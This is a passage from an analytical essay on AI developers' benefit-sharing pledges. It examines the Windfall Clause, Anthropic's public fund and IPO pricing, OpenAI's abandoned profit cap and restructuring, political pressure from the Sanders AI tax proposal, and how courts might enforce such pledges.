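As O'Keefe acknowledged, this reasoning is much weaker for a likely leader. The hypothetical leader's $60 billion cost comes to $6 billion a year when spread evenly over all future years at a 10% discount rate. The developer would need taxable income of $60 billion a year to stay within the guide.

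The comparison with options no longer helps either. Facebook's options were cheap in 2005 largely because enormous success was unlikely, but options in a company with a 30% chance of a windfall are valuable from the start. Boards still grant valuable options because they expect an executive's work in return. Directors of a likely leader would similarly have to argue that the pledge brings benefits worth about $60 billion. A court might well defer to them if they sincerely believed it, but they could no longer defend the pledge as cheap.

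The low-cost defence is also weaker for start-ups. The start-up's pledge is small in dollars but takes 9% of the company's value, and any gift from a start-up with no taxable income exceeds the guide of 10% of taxable income. Directors of a diversified laggard can make this defence most easily.

Public benefit corporations have more freedom to share. In its registration statement, Anthropic told investors that it must balance their financial interests against its public mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its directors can therefore count the public's gain as a reason to share, and don't have to show that every dollar shared earns the company goodwill. Alphabet, Google's parent, is an ordinary corporation, so its directors would still need a business case for sharing.

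But the duty to balance these interests doesn't require directors to share any particular amount, and Delaware law gives the public no right to sue if they balance badly. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reported that the company's filing left it "wiggle room" between its mission and its profits. The law also doesn't compensate shareholders, who can still respond to a costly pledge by paying less for the stock.

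### What Anthropic's share offering can tell us

When Anthropic went public in November 2026, investors priced a developer that had just made a large sharing commitment. They had known about its Public Benefit Fund for a month, but had few details at first. Three days after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted that Anthropic hadn't disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its support. The Information's *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* reported that financial figures Anthropic gave prospective investors included a non-cash expense for charitable giving.

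Buyers who disliked these commitments would have little power to change them. They could only offer a lower price or decline to buy. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the founders' single special share carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four.

Many investors bought shares anyway. Anthropic charged $83 a share, above its planned range of $70 to $78, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). The initial sale raised $81.3 billion, breaking the $75 billion record SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The banks handling the sale then used their option to buy extra shares, which brought the public offering to $93.5 billion. Seven technology companies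 bought another $26 billion of non-voting stock at the same price, bringing the total to $119.5 billion before fees, according to Anthropic.

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offering price, while the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026). They closed the next day at $88.91, still 7% above the offering price.

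The fund didn't prevent a record sale, but its effect on the price is hard to detect because it would be small compared with everything else that moved the stock. If investors expected the fund to give away its whole 5% at once and saw no benefit to the company, a share that sold for $83 would otherwise have sold for about $87.40, or $4.40 more. On the first morning of trading, the price fell by more than $14 in roughly half an hour. Mowshowitz reported a drop comparable to the fund's hypothetical effect when prediction markets marked Anthropic down by about 4% on news of its third-quarter revenue.

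Comparing valuations before and after the announcement doesn't help either. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May (Roytburg, *What's rarer than a unicorn?*, 2026), and its value had risen by more than half by November. The fund shouldn't get credit for that rise, or blame for the company falling short of an earlier $2 trillion expectation (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, 2026). In percentage terms, the shortfall was five times as large as the fund's initial stake. AI stocks had been falling for weeks, and OpenAI had also lowered its target valuation to $1.25 trillion.

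Some buyers had other reasons to invest, as five of the seven companies in the private sale already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity. Zinner found that $12.5 billion of the purchases, by Google and the chipmaker AMD, counted towards financing they had already agreed to provide. The public offering also covered only about 6% of Anthropic's shares, and Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees can't sell most of their stock until spring. The early price was therefore based on trading in a small part of the company's stock.

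Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, because shareholders also pay for Anthropic's matches of employees' gifts. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that the matches could be worth $53 billion, on top of about $80 billion for the fund.

We also can't work out from the offering what a pledge tied to a windfall would cost Anthropic, because the share price doesn't separate the value of its chance of winning from the rest of its value. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 30% chance of the $2 trillion windfall would leave $900 billion for everything else, and a 10% pledge would cost 4% of the company's value. A 60% chance would leave $300 billion, and the same pledge would cost 8%.

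To estimate how investors price a pledge, researchers would need several developers that were already publicly traded to announce pledges on different days, each without other major news. They could then compare the change in each developer's share price with the changes at similar companies that had pledged nothing. SpaceX was already public when Musk promised a share to every American child, but investors had to guess whether he or all the shareholders would pay.

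## Do recruiting and politics give leading developers a reason to sign?

The second reply to the critic is that a leading developer may also gain more from a pledge, because it has more staff to keep and more to fear from governments than a laggard does. That would count against the claim that the benefits of signing grow more slowly than the cost. In the 2060 example, each percentage point of *p* adds $649 million to a developer's expected cost. The help with recruiting and keeping staff is probably worth less than that. Political protection might be worth that much if the government is seriously threatening to take much more than the pledge would.

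### Where the 38% figure comes from

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that signing the Windfall Clause could help a firm attract and keep AI researchers. They point to staff protests at Google and Microsoft over controversial uses of AI, and cite a finding that firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility pay 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. AI developers would save enormous sums if that were true of them, but the research behind the figure points to a smaller effect.

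The figure comes from the working-paper version of Nyborg and Zhang (2011), *Is corporate social responsibility associated with lower wages?*, which combines official Norwegian wage records for about 109,000 employees with surveys of students and young professionals. Respondents named up to five companies they would most like to work for and ticked the qualities they associated with each. A company's score was the share of respondents naming it who ticked "corporate social responsibility".

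The 38% is the estimated pay gap between a company that all its admirers thought responsible and one that none of them did, but no company in the data scored above 88%. The estimate also doesn't control for industry, and oil companies may pay more than care providers for reasons unrelated to reputation. When Nyborg and Zhang controlled for industry, the gap for men fell to 24%. When they also controlled for other qualities, such as innovation and gender equality, the gap was 18% for men and only about 6% for women.

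Even these percentages are a little too high, because the researchers treated coefficients from a model of log wages as percentages. The correct conversion lowers 38% to 32% and 18% to 16%. On the lower estimate, a company that scored 20 percentage points better than a rival would pay men about 3.5% less.

Nyborg and Zhang also made a preliminary check using the self-reported hourly pay of just over 3,000 young professionals in each of two years. These people had studied subjects such as engineering, computing and business, so they resembled an AI developer's staff more closely than the full sample did. The check found no clear link between pay and reputation, but its sample was much smaller and it relied on people reporting their wages accurately.

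The main result doesn't prove that a good reputation causes lower pay, either. Interesting work might let a company pay less and also impress applicants. Earning a good reputation also usually costs money. Nyborg (2014), in *Do responsible employers attract responsible employees?*, cautioned that lower wages don't necessarily make responsible firms more profitable.

### Experiments with job seekers

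Experiments are better evidence of cause and effect, because researchers randomly choose which workers hear about an employer's good works. *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hedblom, Hickman and List, 2019) reports one with more than 1,100 job seekers. Presenting the work as socially oriented attracted 25% more applicants, about as many as a 36% pay rise would have. The people it attracted were also more productive and did better work.

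The researchers found that the social message and higher wages reinforced each other, and they recommended using both. An employer therefore couldn't safely assume that its reputation would make up for cutting pay by a third.

*Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) reports experiments in online labour marketplaces in which people asked for less pay after learning about an employer's social responsibility. But *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (List and Momeni, 2021) found that workers misbehaved more when their employer told them about its good works, perhaps because being part of something charitable made them feel entitled to misbehave.

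All of these workers were choosing or doing fairly ordinary, often short jobs. An AI researcher deciding where to spend several years has much more to consider, including colleagues, computing power and the freedom to publish.

### Would AI researchers respond the same way?

AI researchers also have far more money at stake. According to a report that O'Keefe and colleagues cite, typical AI specialists at top technology firms could expect $300,000 to $500,000 a year in 2018. In 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. People who are already rich can afford to choose an employer on principle, so a pledge might sway them more than it would sway a data-entry worker. But choosing on principle also costs them more, since a 16% discount on a $100 million offer is $16 million.

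Some researchers seem to prefer a developer with a reputation for caution. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. Anthropic's founders had already promised most of their wealth to charity, but the company was also growing fast, its stock was rising sharply, and it was known for its safety research, so we can't tell from this figure how much the promise mattered, if at all.

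A cleaner test would check whether more candidates accept a developer's job offers after it makes a pledge, with pay and research unchanged. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund won't provide such a test because the company went public a month after announcing the fund, which changed what its stock was worth to new staff.

Many of Anthropic's employees use its gift-matching scheme, but they decide whether to give and which charity to support. A pledge of company profits reduces the value of every employee's stock, including that of employees who would rather keep the money. In the investor example, a pledge took about 7% of the hypothetical leader's value, so an employee with $5 million of its stock would lose about $330,000. The pledge helps with recruiting only if staff value it at more than they lose, and candidates who care mainly about money may ask for extra stock to make up for the loss.

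### Why leaders have more to fear from governments

O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that a government may be less likely to seize or heavily tax a firm that has promised to share its windfall. People who expect to benefit might even press politicians to leave the firm alone. This protection should be worth most to a likely leader, which has the most to lose.

Leading developers also depend more on government approval. In July 2026 the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). A developer without such powerful models has much less to lose from a slow decision.

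Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, made the harshest proposal in Washington. His American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would make AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales hand over half their stock in a one-time tax, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). A seven-member board would oversee the shares and their voting rights. The fund could pay out 5% of its value each year, and Sanders estimated that people would initially receive about $1,000 each.

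The tax would reach well beyond the leaders, because it also covers data centres, computing infrastructure and robotics. It would cover companies that sell AI models only if they trained those models with more than a set amount of computing power, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*. Even so, a leader worth $900 billion would lose $450 billion, a laggard worth $20 billion would lose $10 billion, and a start-up with sales below the threshold would lose nothing. Leaders could also find it harder to pay their staff. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) explains that a company issuing new shares, including to employees, would have to give half of them to the government.

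Developers had reason to doubt that the bill would pass. Roll Call thought it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress, and the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) noted that companies might challenge it as unconstitutional. Democrats have since won the midterm elections, but President Trump could veto a similar bill in the next Congress.

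But Trump liked the idea of a public stake. In June he said that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner in the companies. He was discussing voluntary stakes, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). Developers therefore faced pressure from both parties, but the White House's terms were much gentler than Sanders's.

### What the developers offered, and when

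OpenAI's interest in a public stake began before the Sanders bill. By June 2026, White House officials had been discussing the idea with Altman for more than a year, according to a CNBC report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). By early July, OpenAI was in preliminary talks about giving the government 5% of the company, a tenth of what Sanders wanted, and hoped other developers would give similar stakes. Axios reported that such a deal would probably need an act of Congress.

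Investors told Axios that the idea looked like a "PR stunt". One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic called it a "political move" to win favour with the administration.

In the podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations suggested that OpenAI was short of money and wanted to show investors, before it sold shares to the public, that the government was on its side and would steer contracts its way. The government already owned about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, and Mallaby cited a report that the commerce secretary had urged other technology companies to consider buying Intel's chips. His co-host, Rebecca Patterson, thought OpenAI had plenty of access to capital. If Mallaby is right, OpenAI made the offer because it was financially weak, even though its models were among the best.

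Anthropic announced its own 5% fund on October 18, 16 days before the midterms and a month before its shares began trading. In *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, Rao (2026) noted the coming share sale and the public's increasingly negative reaction to AI. Musk made his promise the next day.

This timing fits a political motive but doesn't establish one. A company about to go public also has good reason to settle its charitable plans first, so that investors know what they are buying. And the 2026 debate can't explain the promise Anthropic's founders made in 2021, when few politicians had reason to think about taxing the company.

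### Do the offers head off stronger laws?

Some critics think developers make these pledges to gain protection. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) warns that a public fund might simply shield AI companies from regulation and competition. A government that owns part of a company has a financial reason to help it grow, and loses money when its own rules hold the company back. Axios calculated that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion.

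Opponents of regulation also worry about government stakes in AI companies. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* argues that such stakes could protect incumbents and reduce innovation. It adds that the government had not previously taken stakes in an industry's most dominant firms.

Suppose a developer gives away 5% of its stock to reduce the chance of a law that would take 50%. Shareholders gain on average if the gift lowers that chance by more than 10 percentage points. If it lowers the chance by 20 points, shareholders give up 5% of the company but avoid an expected loss of 10%, so the public receives less on average than it would have without the gift. Even delaying the law would help founders and early investors by giving them time to sell some of their shares.

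The critics infer motives mostly from timing, and some evidence points the other way. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that taxes on relevant companies could pay for a universal basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers. A company that only wanted to avoid a compulsory levy would be unlikely to suggest one, although an industry-wide tax would also hit its rivals.

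The threat of a harsh law may also have led developers to make offers they otherwise wouldn't have. R Street's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence*, which opposes all these schemes, argues that the Sanders bill may make the milder ones easier to pass. If so, the public could gain from the bill even if Congress never enacts it.

A benefit-sharing pledge may not satisfy the politicians whom developers most want to appease, because it offers the public money but no power to stop harmful AI developments. Sanders said his plan went further than Altman's because it would let the public "stand up and say no" to such developments.

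### Which benefits could keep up with the cost?

The general goodwill a developer earns from a pledge probably depends more on its fame than on its odds of winning. A well-known company with mediocre models might gain more customers from a pledge than an obscure one with excellent models.

The value of easier recruiting depends mainly on how much a developer spends on staff. Suppose a likely leader spends $10 billion a year on staff and a laggard spends $200 million, and signing lets each pay 5% less. At a 10% discount rate, the savings are worth $5 billion to the leader and $100 million to the laggard. The leader gains 50 times as much, but if its odds of winning are 30% and the laggard's are 0.1%, its expected cost is 300 times as high. The leader would refuse to sign because its expected cost of $19.5 billion exceeds its $5 billion benefit, while the laggard would sign because its expected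 cost of $65 million is less than its $100 million benefit.

The leading developer would have to pay its staff almost 20% less to recover the pledge's full cost through recruiting. The estimated pay gap for Norwegian men was smaller, at 16%, even between companies that all their admirers considered responsible and companies that none of their admirers did. A single promise is unlikely to improve a developer's reputation that much.

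The value of political protection can grow much faster because a levy like Sanders's takes half of the company's value, including the value of its chance at a windfall. The leader worth $900 billion would recover its $19.5 billion if signing lowered the chance of the levy by 4.3 percentage points. If signing also saved $5 billion on staff, a reduction of 3.2 points would be enough.

This protection also becomes more valuable as a windfall gets closer. In the 2060 example, the pledge takes just under 10% of the windfall, and the levy would take 50% of the company. Even a developer whose only value is its chance of winning would therefore recover the cost of the pledge if signing cut the chance of the levy by about 20 percentage points. That figure is the same whether its odds of winning are 1% or 60%. So if every developer's pledge were equally persuasive, the critic could no longer assume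 that the benefits of signing grow more slowly than the cost as a developer's odds improve.

Twenty points is a lot to expect from one company's promise. Politicians would probably pay more attention to a leader than to a little-known laggard, which makes the leader's signature more valuable. But if a leader's pledge did stop the levy, its rivals would also avoid the levy without promising anything. Each leader would therefore prefer that another make the pledge, which may be why OpenAI wanted other developers to give up similar stakes.

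Politicians also have more use for shares they can distribute now than for a payment that may come due in 2060. The Windfall Clause would send much of its money abroad. O'Keefe and colleagues thought this could protect a firm from foreign governments, but it would do less to win over an American senator. So political pressure gives likely leaders more reason to offer stock to Americans than to sign the Windfall Clause.

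## Does a pledge made when it was cheap still bind a developer that gets ahead?

An early pledge can still bind a developer that gets ahead, but probably only if someone outside the company has the legal power to enforce it. In 2019, when OpenAI was a small laboratory with nothing to sell, it promised to limit its investors' returns. It dropped the limit in 2025, when it was worth about $500 billion. The charity that controls it still received about a quarter of the company, largely because of two state attorneys general.

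Supporters of early pledges can accept that developers who are behind sign most readily and give up little when they sign. They can add that one of those developers may later take the lead, and its pledge would then secure part of a windfall for the public, provided the pledge holds.

In the ten-developer example, 42% of developers signed, but the winner had signed only 26% of the time because leaders mostly refused. If the same share had signed before anyone knew who was ahead, the winner would have been a signatory 42% of the time. But early signatories didn't know how much their pledge would cost them, so they may be more likely to abandon it. If late signatories always pay, early pledges make the winner more likely to pay only if each has more than a 62% chance of being kept.

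### How a promise becomes harder to abandon

Reputational lock-in means that a promise becomes harder to abandon as staff, customers and officials come to rely on it. It usually starts with hiring. The more people join a developer because of what it has promised, the more might leave or protest if it changed its mind. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's filings for 2016 and 2017 described its goal as benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Critics later accused the company of using its charitable mission to attract employees before adopting a more commercial structure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control*.

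Next, outsiders make plans that rely on the pledge. A distributor hires staff and designs programmes, a charity counts on a grant, and a politician defends the company partly because it has promised to share. All of them lose something if the money doesn't arrive, and some can retaliate.

Small early payments add to the pressure to keep the pledge. A company that has paid for several years has shown it considers itself bound, and people will notice if it stops. O'Keefe and colleagues also cite research in which people gave more to charity when they committed in advance, partly because people dislike losses. They caution that this may not hold for companies, though it could for the people who run them.

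### Why the pressure may fail when the money arrives

For a pledge to bind, the damage from breaking it has to keep up with the money the developer would save. Suppose a developer that breaks its pledge loses 1% of its profits every year through resignations, lost customers and official hostility. In the 2060 example, a developer whose profits are 0.5% of world output makes $1.34 trillion and owes $10.7 billion. Breaking the pledge would cost it $13.4 billion, so it keeps the pledge.

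A developer with profits of $5 trillion would owe $488 billion, but walking away would cost it only $50 billion, or 1% of its profits. It would have an incentive to pay only if the damage came to almost 10% of its profits. In this example, the incentive disappears when profits reach about $2.69 trillion, barely above the $2.68 trillion windfall threshold, because the rate on additional profits jumps there from 1% to 20%. Lock-in would therefore secure only the small payments.

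The AI researcher Jan Leike made a similar point in a 2020 critique that later appeared online as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*. He wrote that a company making $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for a year. The $10 trillion figure is too high for the schedule in the 2060 example, under which the company would owe about $1.7 trillion, but the company would still have reason to spend heavily on lawyers to avoid paying that amount.

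Employees may also become less likely to defend the pledge as the company grows, because many of them own stock that would be worth more without it. Later investors may never have cared about the pledge, and a developer that needs their money may have to drop it to get funded. In Bova and colleagues' model of an AI race, firms rarely want to withdraw from a pledge, but OpenAI did want to remove its cap.

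### OpenAI's cap on investors' returns

OpenAI was incorporated as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015. Its 2018 Charter, still on its website in June 2026, says that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". The Charter commits OpenAI to using any influence over artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of all, but doesn't promise any particular share of the proceeds. It also promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, and will help that rival instead.

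In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit partnership controlled by its nonprofit, because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and the nonprofit would own everything above that. OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds as its prospects improved and investors' risk fell.

The partnership had about 100 employees and no commercial products. It hoped to build safe AGI first and then work out how to make money. Like a laggard's pledge, the cap would take effect only after a success that looked remote. A few months later, OpenAI made Microsoft its preferred partner for commercializing its technology. Microsoft wasn't part of the first round, according to Fortune (2019), and OpenAI said that later investors would have different caps.

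The 2019 terms had some legal force. Investors and employees signed agreements that put the Charter ahead of their own financial stakes, and board members with such stakes couldn't vote on payouts. But these terms mainly protected the nonprofit from its investors. In the announcement, OpenAI didn't name any outsider who could object if the nonprofit's own board gave up the cap, and it warned that it "may update our implementation as the world changes".

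OpenAI reportedly began loosening the cap well before removing it. An online note, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, collects the evidence. OpenAI negotiated caps investor by investor, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits", apparently meaning the cap for new investors. In 2023 The Information and The Economist reported that caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, after ten years a hundredfold cap would become 619-fold and a ninefold cap 56-fold. OpenAI hadn't acknowledged the change when the note appeared.

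In May 2025, OpenAI said it would drop the cap and give everyone ordinary stock. Altman told reporters that demand for AI tools had far exceeded expectations and that the new structure would make it easier to raise capital (Fortune, 2025). The company said its mission required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions.

By then the cap was no longer remote. At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of about $500 billion, anyone who invested when it was worth less than $5 billion would have reached a hundredfold return, ignoring dilution from later share sales.

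### What the attorneys general changed

Under OpenAI's first restructuring plan, announced in December 2024, the nonprofit would have stopped overseeing the business and become a minority shareholder that funded work in areas such as health and education. OpenAI changed the plan after "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

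The attorneys general of Delaware and California had a legal basis for intervening that an ordinary critic lacks. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. California's supervises charitable assets held in the state. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, spent more than a year on her review and hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser.

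OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has a 26% stake and kept the power to appoint the company's whole board, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. It also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises far enough.

The attorneys general also obtained safeguards on control. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A foundation committee can stop a model's release. Critics doubt that this control will have much effect, because the same people sit on both boards, with one exception at first. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called it "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), saying there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

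The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) puts many of these terms in a signed agreement. A San Francisco court will hear any disputes, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. OpenAI must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before the foundation approves certain major changes, such as a sale of control or a new mission. The agreement also records that the attorney general relied on what OpenAI told him. Reputational lock-in is supposed to create the same kind of official reliance, but here a court can enforce the agreement.

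The agreement with California has gaps. The foundation's board may still give up the special shares that let it appoint the company's directors. The agreement also doesn't require the foundation to spend any particular amount by any date, although Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the foundation would initially focus on a $25 billion commitment to health and to protection against AI's risks.

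### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, tried to enforce its original mission in court. He accused the company and Altman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unfairly. He wanted the court to undo the restructuring.

OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported on May 18 that, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the jury decided only that Musk had missed a three-year deadline, not whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

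Musk's lawyers said they would appeal, and no appeals court appears to have ruled yet. The separate question of whether OpenAI and Microsoft had broken antitrust law was still open in May, according to SFist (2026). The verdict also did not settle whether donors to a nonprofit AI laboratory can sue over this kind of restructuring, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*.

Time limits on lawsuits can also protect a pledge. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that under Delaware law, shareholders who object to a Windfall Clause would generally have three years from the signing to challenge it. They cite a case in which investors sued in 1990 over a shipping contract their company had signed in 1986. The court held that they were too late, even though the company was still making payments. So a developer's shareholders would probably lose their chance to object long before a windfall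 arrived. But Musk's case shows that someone trying to hold a developer to its promise can also sue too late.

### Was the promise broken or kept?

OpenAI had told the public that its nonprofit would own any returns beyond a fixed limit. It removed that limit when keeping it became expensive, as early investors were approaching it and the company wanted new investors. OpenAI still raised more money afterward, and IBTimes UK's *Jury Throws Out Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit in Under Two Hours* reports that investors valued the company at $852 billion in March 2026.

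OpenAI wouldn't have had to give a charity 26% of its stock if it had never made a charitable promise. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the original plan, compares the nonprofit's stake at each stage. Before the restructuring, the nonprofit had about 2% of the equity, according to 2023 reporting, plus all profits above the caps. In January 2025, reports put its proposed stake at about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used.

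The final stake was therefore 7 to 17 percentage points larger than the one in that proposal, a difference worth $35 billion to $85 billion at the October valuation. The attorneys general probably deserve some credit for the increase, though their published terms are mostly about control and don't specify a percentage.

Whether the foundation gained or lost overall depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. OpenAI hasn't disclosed its caps, so the table uses an assumed limit of $1 trillion on what investors could have received in total. Under the old terms, the nonprofit gets 2% of the value up to that limit and all of the value above it, while under the new terms it gets 26% of all the value. The table excludes the warrant, whose size OpenAI also hasn't disclosed.

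| OpenAI's total value | Nonprofit's share under the old terms | Nonprofit's share under the new terms |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.02 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.02 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $19.02 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

On these assumptions, the old terms are better for the nonprofit once OpenAI is worth more than about $1.3 trillion. OpenAI would have to be worth more than that if the caps were higher, or if they did rise by 20% a year. A generous warrant would also narrow the gap between the old and new terms.

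The restructuring thus gave the public more if OpenAI is merely very successful and less if it earns a windfall. That is a reasonable trade for a charity that wants money soon, but a windfall is the outcome a benefit-sharing pledge is meant to cover. Not For Private Gain said it would be good news if the new stake and warrant were worth about as much as the old claim, judged by the projections OpenAI had given investors, but called this unlikely.

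OpenAI's case therefore gives only limited support for reputational lock-in. The company's reputation and staff didn't save the cap. The public kept a large stake because a charity already owned the business, and because officials could have sued if OpenAI had tried to take that stake away cheaply. A commercial developer that signed a pledge wouldn't have a charity as its parent, so the contract would have to provide similar protection.

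### Giving someone the right to sue

The Windfall Clause would let the distributor sue a developer that refused to pay. American courts enforce an exchange more readily than a gift, so O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the distributor to do something in return for the promise, such as publicizing the developer's generosity or setting up programmes.

They think the clause could bind a developer even if it got nothing in return. Under a widely cited summary of American contract law, a promise to a charity can be binding without proof that anyone relied on it. California and New York are stricter and require proof that the charity or someone else acted on the promise. A distributor that had hired staff and recruited other signatories should meet that test.

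Early payments would help show that the developer meant to be bound. The same summary describes a donor who promises a university $100,000 in five instalments and dies after paying two. Because the university relied on the promise in continuing its fundraising campaign, the donor's estate must pay the rest. Under the schedule in the 2060 example, though, a developer pays nothing until its profits reach 0.1% of world output, or about $126 billion a year now. Few developers would therefore have a record of payments before a windfall was close. A contract could fix this by requiring a token payment every year from signing.

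The distributor may also need supervision. Usually only a state attorney general can sue a charity's managers for misusing its money, and attorneys general often have little incentive to do so. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest adapting a proposal by the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne for charities to hire an outside party with a contractual right to monitor and sue them.

### Who can change the terms?

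A right to sue does little to protect a pledge if the developer can rewrite it first. OpenAI's 2019 cap was vulnerable because OpenAI and its investors largely controlled changes to it, and all of them stood to gain from loosening it. A pledge would be more durable if any change needed the distributor's written consent, just as changes to the California agreement effectively need the attorney general's.

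Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, is protected less completely. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman describe the original rules, which they helped write as the company's lawyers. A large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement, but the required majority would grow over time, on the theory that the commitment should become firmer as the technology becomes more powerful. The company and long-standing groups of stockholders could enforce the trust, but the authors don't mention any such right for the public.

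A rising threshold is a sensible answer to growing stakes because it lets a young company correct its mistakes, then makes the promise harder to escape as the temptation grows. A benefit-sharing contract could do the same by letting the developer change the terms for a few years and then requiring the distributor's consent to any change.

### What a court would order

Even a developer that is clearly in the wrong may do better by breaking the contract. John Bridge, then a law student, examined this in *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*. A developer can pay what it owes, or refuse and accept some chance that a court will make it pay the same amount plus legal fees. Lawyers call refusing an "efficient breach" when it is the cheaper option. In the 2060 example, a developer with a 70% chance of losing in court could spend up to $146 billion fighting a $488 billion bill and still expect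 to spend less than by paying it.

The problem is worse if a developer breaks the agreement before the windfall arrives, for example by selling its most promising technology to a company that never signed. Under English law, an injured party can recover only losses that both sides could have regarded as "not unlikely" when they made the contract. A court ignores a lost opportunity that was only "remote speculation". The directors could approve an early pledge because a windfall was so improbable, but the developer can use the same improbability to argue that it owes almost no damages.

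The distributor could instead ask for specific performance, an order to do what the contract says. English courts won't grant one if the promise was a pure gift or if they think money would be adequate compensation. They also won't force a developer to break a later contract with a buyer who acted in good faith.

Under O'Keefe and colleagues' clause, the sale price would count towards the developer's profits, so selling at a fair price wouldn't let its shareholders escape the obligation. This works for a single enormous payment. But a developer with no other profits could license its technology for $100 billion a year, stay below the current $126 billion threshold, and owe nothing, however long the payments continued.

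Bridge suggests several fixes. The contract could state that both sides consider a windfall a realistic possibility, which might stop the developer from later calling it speculative. But he thinks a court would probably strike out this clause as a penalty, because it could expose the developer to enormous damages. The contract could also let a panel of experts estimate the loss, though the developer would have a strong incentive to appoint people sceptical of AI.

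His most promising suggestion is to pledge shares instead of cash. English courts treat some shares as unique, so a court is more likely to order a developer to hand them over. Shares that a distributor already holds are safer still, because the distributor doesn't need to sue for them. OpenAI's foundation is broadly protected this way now. But giving a distributor shares in advance removes the Windfall Clause's main attraction for a developer, which is that signing costs so little.

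None of this would help if the developer became too powerful for the courts to control. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a company with a windfall would be among the most powerful organisations in the world, and might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest making the developer pay the distributor's legal fees and giving the distributor access to any AI that would give the developer an advantage in court. Both would help in an ordinary lawsuit, but not against a developer prepared to ignore the verdict.

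### Promises that depend on the board

Many of the sharing promises AI developers have made so far let the people who would give up the money decide whether to do so. Anthropic's board can choose whether to add to the first 5% in its Public Benefit Fund, and each founder can revoke their promise to give away 80% of their wealth.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but its board still makes these decisions. In an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November 2026, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrated what the status changes with Musk's offer for Twitter, which was far more than advisers thought the company was worth. Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they believed Musk would run it badly. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also have weighed the public's interest, but they would still have been free to accept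 the offer.

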